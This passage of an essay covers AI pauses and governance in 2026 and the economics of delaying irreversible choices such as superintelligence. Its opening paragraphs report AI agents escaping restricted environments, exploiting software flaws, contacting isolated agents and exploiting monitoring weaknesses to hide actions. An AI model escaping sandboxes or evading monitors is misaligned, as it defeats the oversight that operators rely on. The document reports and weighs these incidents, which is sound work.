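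In September OpenAI paused again, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the faults and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

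OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

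A hopeful reader can point out that OpenAI noticed a relatively small failure, stopped valuable work, looked for related faults and repaired them. It also let outsiders look for faults and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Engineers in other dangerous industries learn in a similar way. Anthropic's review shows that one company's public admission can lead another to discover its own mistakes.

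A pessimist can reply that OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when the repairs were good enough to start again. OpenAI had been training for three weeks by the time anyone outside the company could object. Both companies also stopped only after their models had gained access to systems that were supposed to be off limits. So the pauses are decent evidence that companies can correct mistakes they notice and survive, but much weaker evidence that a company would give up a step that looked safe and promised a decisive lead.

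In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. This is the only step a company can take alone. It would help outsiders check whether a rival had slowed down, which could make the other two steps easier, but it wouldn't slow anyone down by itself.

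Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks slowing AI development would not be enough. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that the danger comes from reaching superintelligence at all, so governments should prohibit it everywhere. His objection is strong if nobody will ever be able to control such a system, but weaker if researchers could learn how with more time.

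### What governments did

On 29 September Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to do the same, and have a board committee oversee the results.

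The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories set no penalties, put no government agency in charge and did not specify what auditors must test. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which has proved risky in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts, even though accounting had far more detailed rules then than AI auditing has now.

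The White House and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have kept the easier promises, but it will be harder to tell whether an auditor who discovered a serious danger could delay a profitable model.

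The American government has also used much stronger powers. In an essay for Persuasion, Miotti describes how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April because of its hacking abilities, then released a weaker version, Fable 5. The administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using the models, which forced Anthropic to disable both. This shows that a government can make a company withdraw a model if it sees a threat to national security. But export controls restrict who can use a model, so they would not have stopped Anthropic from training a more powerful one for Americans.

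Progress with China has been modest. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), which the two governments will use to alert each other to serious incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

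The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Three days before the meeting, the American government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China promised more cooperation on AI but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

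An alert channel may stop an accident from turning into a war while both sides go on building the weapons that make such an accident dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could communicate quickly in an emergency. By 1986, their combined nuclear stockpiles had roughly doubled.

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy such systems. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill carries penalties of up to twenty years in prison and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled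 Congress.

The Democrats' win in both chambers in November, noted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), improves those odds somewhat. But unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. They would then need Trump's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Trump told the UN in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he seemed to be talking about AI in general.

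In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill, drafted by ControlAI, on 8 September. More than seventy MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament listed the bill for a second reading on 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without the government's backing, since bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

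Anyone drafting such a ban has to define something that doesn't exist yet. Sanders and Casar's definition includes AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most domains. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that could damage national security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. Regulators could test a finished system against either definition, but by then somebody would already have built what the law forbids. Sobel would therefore also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that somebody could use to build a superintelligence.

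Miotti thinks a ban on superintelligence is enforceable now because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines for producing them, and the data centres are visible in satellite images. He expects enforcement to become harder as algorithms improve and hardware shrinks. Legislators who wait until superintelligence is plainly close may no longer be able to enforce a ban.

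### The November warning

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences. He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improved itself without constraints or was a thousand times more capable than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his view that a good future probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

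Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian's alternative, quoted in Common Dreams, is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an international agreement with China. Wang said separately that Meta had already delayed its Muse model for months to work on safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg had urged every lab to devote most of its computing power to customers instead of self-improving AI.

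Wang's warning fits the pessimistic account well, because he helps direct the race and says it is heading somewhere bad, yet his company stays in it. It also fits the example where every company would prefer a general pause but doesn't trust all its rivals to join. The two explanations have different remedies, since reliable inspections would help only if the companies really want to stop together. We can't tell from a public statement which explanation is right, because a company that secretly hoped to race alone would also want everyone else to slow down.

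Wang may be wrong about how close superintelligence is. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* calls his post one executive's assessment, and adds that fully autonomous AI development has not happened and isn't inevitable. His prediction that AI will soon surpass everyone at nearly everything is also advertising for his industry's products.

### Is the alarm misplaced?

If superintelligence isn't coming, governments' decisions not to ban it don't show poor judgment. In a reply to Miotti published by Persuasion, one critic disputes that superintelligence is coming. The critic argues that intelligence covers many different abilities, so it makes little sense to ask when machines will have more of it than people. The critic adds that computers have long helped to write their own programs, and that nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off. AI could also help people survive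 other dangers, according to the critic, since a system that could help design a deadly virus might also help scientists develop a vaccine against it.

Sobel's definition does not require anyone to measure intelligence, only to judge whether a system could overpower the authorities. AI improvement may well level off, but that could happen far beyond human ability. Airliners stopped getting faster decades ago, but they are still much faster than birds. The objection about vaccines is good, and a ban that also stopped narrower medical systems would be hard to defend. But a vaccine has to arrive in time and reach billions of people, whereas a virus spreads by itself.

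The critic also says AI is more transparent than older software because people can now read a chatbot's deliberations by clicking on its "thinking" indicator. This is less reassuring given the weaknesses METR and Redwood found, which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, thinks there is no risk that superintelligence is coming. She fears the people who control today's AI, which governments and companies can already use to watch, manipulate and attack people. If she is right, banning superintelligence would not address the main danger. An accord that lets the same companies choose their own auditors would not do much about it either.

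The Persuasion critic wants regulation like the rules governments made for railways, aviation and nuclear energy. Independent experts would monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, under clear standards set by government. This would be considerably stricter than the White House accord, which requires no government approval. So someone can reject the idea of superintelligence and still think today's institutions are inadequate for AI.

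Aviation shows how this kind of regulation usually develops. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created a federal agency to run air traffic control. Flying became much safer because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. The same approach could work when AI agents break into a website, and to some extent it already has. But it only works if there are still people able to change the rules after an accident.

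## When is it better to wait, and what does waiting cost?

If today's institutions can't reliably correct a permanent mistake, the obvious advice is to postpone permanent decisions until they can. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to develop wild land worked out when this advice is right. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work published the same year by the French economist Claude Henry showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could make people too willing to take irreversible steps.

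Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument for waiting in its simplest form. A government can develop a piece of land now or leave it wild. Development is permanent, but if the government leaves the land wild, it can still choose either use later, when it will know more about what each is worth. Earlier analysts, including Fisher by his own account, replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and compared the averages, which left out the advantage of choosing later with better information.

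Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open while one can still learn something relevant to it. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain future values of the two uses, the option value is E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]), where E means the average over all possibilities. It is never negative, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk. Fisher shows that the same mathematics applies to a company deciding when to build a factory. In both cases, being able to wait has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting.

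### A worked example

Suppose a government could release a genetically modified mosquito that would spread through the wild and that nobody could ever recall. It has a 60% chance of ending malaria, worth +100, and a 40% chance of doing equally large damage to wildlife and crops, worth −100. Releasing it now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average.

Waiting five years for more research would shrink both payoffs by a tenth, to +90 and −90. If the research showed whether the mosquito was safe, the government would release it only if it was, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. If the research showed nothing, the government would release it anyway, and waiting would be worth 18. The difference, 36, is the option value. The gain over acting now is slightly smaller, 34, because releasing the mosquito now is worth 20 rather than 18.

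Waiting could be worthwhile even if it took much longer to learn the truth. If every five years of delay reduced the remaining payoffs by a tenth, the government could wait fifty years and still do slightly better than by acting at once (60 × 0.9^10 ≈ 20.9).

Research seldom reveals the whole truth, though. Suppose it gives only a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is right with probability *q*. If the government acts only on a favourable signal, it gains 90 when the mosquito is safe and the signal is right, and loses 90 when the mosquito is harmful and the signal is wrong. Waiting is then worth 90 × [0.6*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*)] = 90(*q* − 0.4). This exceeds 20 only when *q* is above about 0.62. When *q* is 0.6 or below, the government would do better to ignore the signal.

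So ignorance alone doesn't justify delay. A government that knows little and won't learn much more by waiting should decide now, on the evidence it has. If it expects to lose on average by acting now, it should refuse, and it loses nothing by continuing to refuse until it learns enough to change its mind.

How much the government must learn depends on how sure it already is. If the mosquito were as likely to be safe as not, acting now would be worth nothing, and any signal better than a coin toss would make waiting worthwhile. If the government were 90% sure that the mosquito was safe, acting now would be worth 80, and the signal would have to be correct about 99% of the time to justify the delay.

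Whether it is better to wait also depends on the size of the possible loss. If a harmful mosquito would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, releasing it now would be worth −340, so the government would certainly hold back. After waiting, it could act on a favourable signal only if the signal was right at least 87% of the time. A society whose judgement never became that good would have to refuse for ever. This matters for decisions about the next million years because the loss from a permanent mistake could be far larger than the gain from a success.

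The government may also be wrong about how good its signal is. If it believes its scientists are right 80% of the time, it will expect waiting to be worth 36. But if they are right only 55% of the time and it follows their advice, it will get 13.5, less than if it had acted at once.

This reasoning works best for all-or-nothing choices like this one. When people can choose how much to invest, the case for holding back has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* states in its abstract that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but can fail for people who strongly dislike having more in one period and less in another.

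### Danger during the wait

Something terrible may also happen while people wait. Suppose a drug-resistant form of malaria could cause an epidemic during the five years, and an immediate release would prevent it. Suppose also that the epidemic would be as bad as releasing a harmful mosquito. If the chance of the epidemic is *d* and waiting would otherwise be worth *V*, then waiting is worth (1 − *d*)*V* − 100*d*.

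| Chance that the signal is right | Value of waiting if no epidemic happens | Chance of an epidemic at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | Never worthwhile |
| 70% | 27 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 36 | 12% |
| 90% | 45 | 17% |
| 100% | 54 | 22% |

A danger counts against waiting only if acting sooner would reduce it. The government's decision about mosquitoes doesn't affect the chance of a nuclear war in the next five years, so that chance is no reason to hurry. People who want to develop superintelligence quickly often say that it would protect humanity from wars and pandemics. If so, those dangers are a reason not to wait. But if the race to build it makes war more likely, slowing down could reduce that danger.

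### Controlling a technology early or late

The example assumes that the government can still say no after five years. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that this assumption often fails, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee what it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People had built their cities around cars by the time they understood what cars did to cities and the air.

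Suppose that over a technology's first thirty years, the chance that regulators understand its main danger rises steadily from 20% to 90%, while the chance that they can still do something about it falls steadily from 90% to 20%. The chance of both is 18% at the beginning and end, and peaks at about 30% halfway through. Choosing the best moment helps, but regulators would still probably fail. If they could keep the chance of being able to act at 60%, their chance of success at the end would be 54%.

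Collingridge therefore focused less on finding the right moment than on keeping mistakes correctable. He wanted people to develop technologies in small steps, choose flexible designs and learn quickly from small mistakes. For instance, the government could begin with a mosquito whose modification dies out after a few generations. This approach is harder to use for superintelligence. A system that behaved well in small trials might behave differently once it was powerful enough to resist correction, and the trials would not reveal this.

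Waiting is less valuable when someone else may act in the meantime, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, but a neighbouring country may release the mosquito during the wait whatever the research shows. If it does, the result is worth 18. Waiting is then better than acting now only if there is at least a 22% chance that the neighbour holds back. Similarly, a country that expects its rivals to go ahead with AI regardless gains little from what it learns by waiting.

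### When refusing is irreversible too

Many laws and treaties call for extra caution about irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stricter versions of this precautionary principle forbid a new technology until its developers have proved it safe.

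In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when regulators face a harm that may be irreversible and don't know how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to pay for an option to prevent it later. This applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to law. It justifies paying a limited price for flexibility, which could mean measures well short of a ban.

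Sunstein also noticed that people use "irreversible" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that a step removes future choices, and sometimes that it destroys something unique that money can't replace, such as a species or an ancient forest. Option value can't explain the whole objection to destroying the forest, because someone may object even if nobody will ever learn anything new about its value.

He criticizes the stricter principle because there are often irreversible losses on both sides. Society can't get back money it has spent on equipment for cutting emissions, just as it can't easily get back a stable climate. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same point about costs in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and mentions fishing fleets as an example of equipment with only one use. A precautionary principle strict enough to forbid every step that might cause irreversible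 harm would forbid both releasing the mosquito and leaving people to die of malaria.

But an irreversible loss is different from an irreversible decision. If the government waits five years, the people who die of malaria in that time are gone for good, but it can still release the mosquito afterward, whereas it could never undo a release made now. Declining to act therefore usually keeps more options open, even when people die as a result. The exceptions are refusals that destroy the means of changing one's mind, such as a worldwide ban whose enforcers become too powerful for anyone to remove.

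### What delay costs the universe

For someone who counts everybody who could ever live, delay in settling space seems to lose an enormous number of lives, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives this energy could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives. If people lived as computer simulations instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

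In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astronomer Ćirković adds that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Clusters of galaxies will become increasingly isolated until no signal can pass between them, so a civilisation that waits too long would lose access to distant resources. He assumes that advanced civilisations want to have as many moments of conscious experience as possible over their whole history, though he calls this assumption highly uncertain.

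An earlier version of Ćirković's paper estimated that each century of delay loses at least 10^46 lives, which is 100 million times Bostrom's figure for simulated people. Bostrom objects that this estimate assumes a civilisation could put all the energy to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to progress as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity has a billion years to use them, a ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of that time, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, and a ten-year delay makes up for the lost time if it lowers the risk by just 1 in 100 million.

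By the same arithmetic, danger during the wait matters a great deal. If some other catastrophe had a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, and acting sooner would remove that danger, waiting ten years would add about half a percentage point of risk. That would be as bad as losing five million years, or half a million times as bad as losing the starlight from those ten years. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning can practically ignore the lost starlight and ask only whether a delay makes a good long-term future more likely.

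Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist. He recognised in 2003 that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, on which people today have obligations only to those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before new technology can save them.

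### Superintelligence for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the benefits of delaying superintelligence against the harms. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the one opponents often make to Russian roulette. Waiting isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

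The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today live another forty years on average. If it goes well, it cures ageing, and everyone has the same yearly risk of death as a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everybody dies at once. When the chance of disaster is *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than forty as long as *x* is below 97%.

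The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only from forty years to sixty, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also says that launching would raise average life expectancy under the original assumptions if the risk were below 97%, but that a 97% risk is not acceptable.

In a more realistic version, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Each year of delay lowers the chance of disaster by a fixed proportion, but one person in forty dies that year. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance, which happens when the remaining risk is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines.

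| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

Waiting is pointless when progress is very slow, as it was for the mosquito when the signal was uninformative. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense when progress is somewhere in between, or when the risk starts very high.

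According to the model's last column, if researchers could lower the risk by 10% a year, the people in charge should launch while there was still a 19% chance of killing everybody. Another year's work would lower that chance by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die of other causes before they could benefit.

Bostrom tests other assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people also value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately. The waits are somewhat longer for people who dislike gambling with their lives.

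The best time to launch also differs from person to person. In the case with a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly reduction, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years, and nearly thirteen years for someone who expects another sixty. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

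### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI arrives after five years. Researchers then reduce the risk very quickly for about four months and fairly quickly for another year, after which progress slows. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for about sixteen months before launching. His overall advice is to develop AGI quickly and then deploy it slowly.

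This is one answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because it places the pause after researchers can see what they have built but before the world depends on it. It only works if someone is able to stop at that point. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently a few months ahead at most, and the pauses AI companies took in 2026 lasted only weeks.

He also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. If systems don't improve between tests, one with an 80% chance of causing disaster would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time, while one with a 20% risk would pass 51% of the time and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

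Even so, tests make waiting more valuable. In the five-year scenario, when nobody knows the starting risk, adding tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, tests shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because people can launch early when the results are good. People need a rule for responding to evidence, because choosing a date in advance loses some of the value of being able to adjust to the results. The rule works only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

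A pause could also go wrong in ways that Bostrom's models leave out. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Research may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computer chips may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. Governments may build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. For these reasons, Bostrom says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

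### Objections to the model

Some readers rejected the person-affecting view. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one compared it to asking what a person should do if he doesn't want to die and doesn't care whether he kills others. The commenter added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Bostrom counts everybody now alive equally, but his model does give no weight to anyone born later. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole and was examining one part of a more complicated ethics.

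Counting future generations greatly changes how long it is best to wait before launching AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Ordinary deaths matter little in such a model because other people replace those who die. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. The best time to launch is then after about 38 years, when the risk from AI has fallen below 1%. Bostrom's model gives a wait of nine years, with the risk from AI at 19%.

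Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other dangers had a 1 in 200 chance of ending humanity each year, for example, the best time to launch would be after 23 years, at a risk of about 4.5%. He also worries that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept much larger risks, so whoever decides when to launch may do so far too early for later generations.

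Another critic thinks Bostrom offers a false choice between building superintelligence, which soon solves almost every problem, and having no hope of becoming wiser, more capable or better coordinated. In the critic's view, people could get very large benefits from more limited technology, including AI systems that lack the independence and generality of a superintelligence. Each improvement in human wisdom would then make a badly judged gamble less likely.

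The objection is fair to the simplest model, where the only alternative is to go without superintelligence forever, but less fair to the later ones. Bostrom accepts that a separate breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting for decades, since people could be more patient if they weren't about to die. If life expectancy without superintelligence rose from forty to eighty years, the nine-year wait would become fifteen.

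But Bostrom treats the speed of safety progress as given, and the critic is right that people could change it. The critic admits there may be obstacles only a superintelligence could overcome, such as weaker AI giving too many people access to weapons of mass destruction. Without such obstacles, better tools and institutions might let researchers reduce the risk by 10% a year instead of 1%. Even in Bostrom's model, people facing a 50% risk would then wait nine years instead of launching immediately.

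## Could humanity stop and reflect before choosing?

Bostrom's models are about how long to wait before switching on superintelligence. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a longer wait, which they call the long reflection. They think that once humanity is safe, it should work out what kind of future would be best before it does anything irreversible.

Ord describes three phases in *The Precipice*. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects on which future to aim for, and finally brings that future about. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he compared this order to putting out fires and installing alarms and sprinklers before deciding how to use one's resources.

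The risk needs to *stay* low. If it were 1% in every century, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection. If it started at 1% and halved each century, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of the idea, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists several suggested lengths for it.

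| Who suggested it | Length |
|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more |
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years |
| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Wei Dai, 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years |

MacAskill gave his two figures eight months apart, and they differ by a factor of 100, so neither seems to come from a calculation. His point was that even a very long delay is short compared with the time available. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is like seven hours of an eighty-year life, and a million years is like a month. But a person who spends seven hours choosing a career gets to have that career, while about 400 generations would live and die during a 10,000-year reflection without seeing its result.

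Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue during the reflection, a period he compares to the Renaissance. People would avoid only the steps that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. Before taking any such step, they would need to be confident about the broad shape of the future they wanted, but not about every detail.

### Who would enforce the pause?

The economist Robin Hanson, a critic cited in *Long reflection*, thinks such a pause would require a world government. Many irreversible changes begin as small local choices. Within a few decades these add up to something that people could reverse only with enormous effort, as happened when cities grew up around cars. Hanson argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and come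 to see it as proper. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Ord's best answer is that the rules could be much narrower. A ban on settling other stars would leave people free to change their religions, cities and economies. He also favours as few binding international rules as possible, because a world government might itself become a permanent tyranny.

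But even a narrow ban would have to be extremely reliable. For a pause to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly chance of somebody breaking it can be no higher than about 1 in 14,000. A million-year pause would have to be as durable as the institutions that sceptics doubt are possible. A single violation might be enough to defeat the ban, if MacAskill is right that a few hours of the Sun's energy could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Ord's answer limits what the enforcers would control, but they would still need a great deal of power.

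Stocker adds in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people would have a strong incentive to cheat. Whoever explored the galaxy first might gain so much that leaving early would be selfishly rational. The more people expected somebody to leave, the less reason they would have to wait. Stocker concludes that everybody would know the pause had no chance of lasting.

That seems too strong, because people may keep an agreement if they are confident enough that others will, as with the AI companies that would all prefer a general pause. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, seven countries with territorial claims and five others agreed to leave the claims unsettled while the treaty lasted, and it has held for more than sixty years, though Antarctica is worth much less than a galaxy. People could also make cheating less tempting, for example by dividing up space in advance, but how to divide it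 is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to answer.

Even if the pause held, it might never end. Ord would call this a failure to achieve humanity's potential if people could end the pause at any time but never did, and an existential catastrophe if some institution made ending it impossible.

### Can safety come first?

Stocker also argues that humanity can't become safe without first making many of the choices it is supposed to postpone. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their intelligence before they reflect, but whether to change human nature is one of the largest questions they would face. If people would accept such a long wait only if they lived much longer, they would also have to decide early whether to extend their lifespans.

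This is a strong objection to doing the phases strictly in order, and Ord partly accepts it. He writes that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is safe, and that people should explore these while they work towards safety. Some steps towards safety are also easier to reverse than others. Countries can leave an inspection treaty or close a vaccine laboratory, but they may be unable to remove a world government with its own army or undo a genetic change that has spread through the population. People could therefore try the reversible steps first and reflect before each of the others, although a sudden danger might not leave them time.

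Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, doubts that people who mainly want to prevent suffering should rely on a later period of reflection. If careful, modest people who are willing to change their minds control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people take charge. Suppose humanity has a one-in-five chance of ever reflecting carefully. Postponing a moral problem until then would do nothing about it in the other four cases.

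### Would people think well during a long pause?

Another critic worries that the long reflection would become a great stagnation, in which people had more time to think but thought worse. Competition gives people a reason to hold accurate beliefs, since an army that misunderstands the world loses battles and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. Without competition, the ideas that spread might be those that are fun to believe or that help people punish those who disagree. If the economy also stopped growing, one person could get richer only at another's expense. People would then choose their conclusions in advance and use moral arguments to win a larger share.

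Competition is a rather unreliable guide to the truth, however. It rewarded accurate artillery, but also nationalism and cigarette advertising. Ord and MacAskill also did not say that the economy should stop growing. It could grow a great deal on Earth over a few centuries. But growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would make it about 10^86 times larger, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. People will therefore have to live with very slow growth eventually, whether or not they stop to reflect.

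The critic's point about evidence is harder to answer, because people often learn what is good by trying it, and they can't learn from experience what a settled galaxy would be like. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that defends a shorter version of the idea, says that every step of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain needs regular checks against the world. The commenter would have people reflect while they expand. This would let them learn from early settlements if they could still change them or call them back.

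As a different check, MacAskill proposed that many cultures coexist and people move fairly freely between them, because migration is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. But a society might attract migrants by exploiting its neighbours. He also suggested that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. The most attractive large countries might then have to refuse newcomers, and migration would no longer show where people prefer to live.

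Values might also drift for the worse without anyone noticing. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and Stocker thinks philosophers in the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. People who grew up in a safe, comfortable world might care less about helping others, since many of today's altruists were moved by an emergency. Long lives could make conformity worse if the same people held the best jobs for centuries. Keeping several independent societies would help, because they would be less likely to all make the same mistake, but it would also make the pause harder to enforce, since any one of them could break it.

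### Whose reflection would it be?

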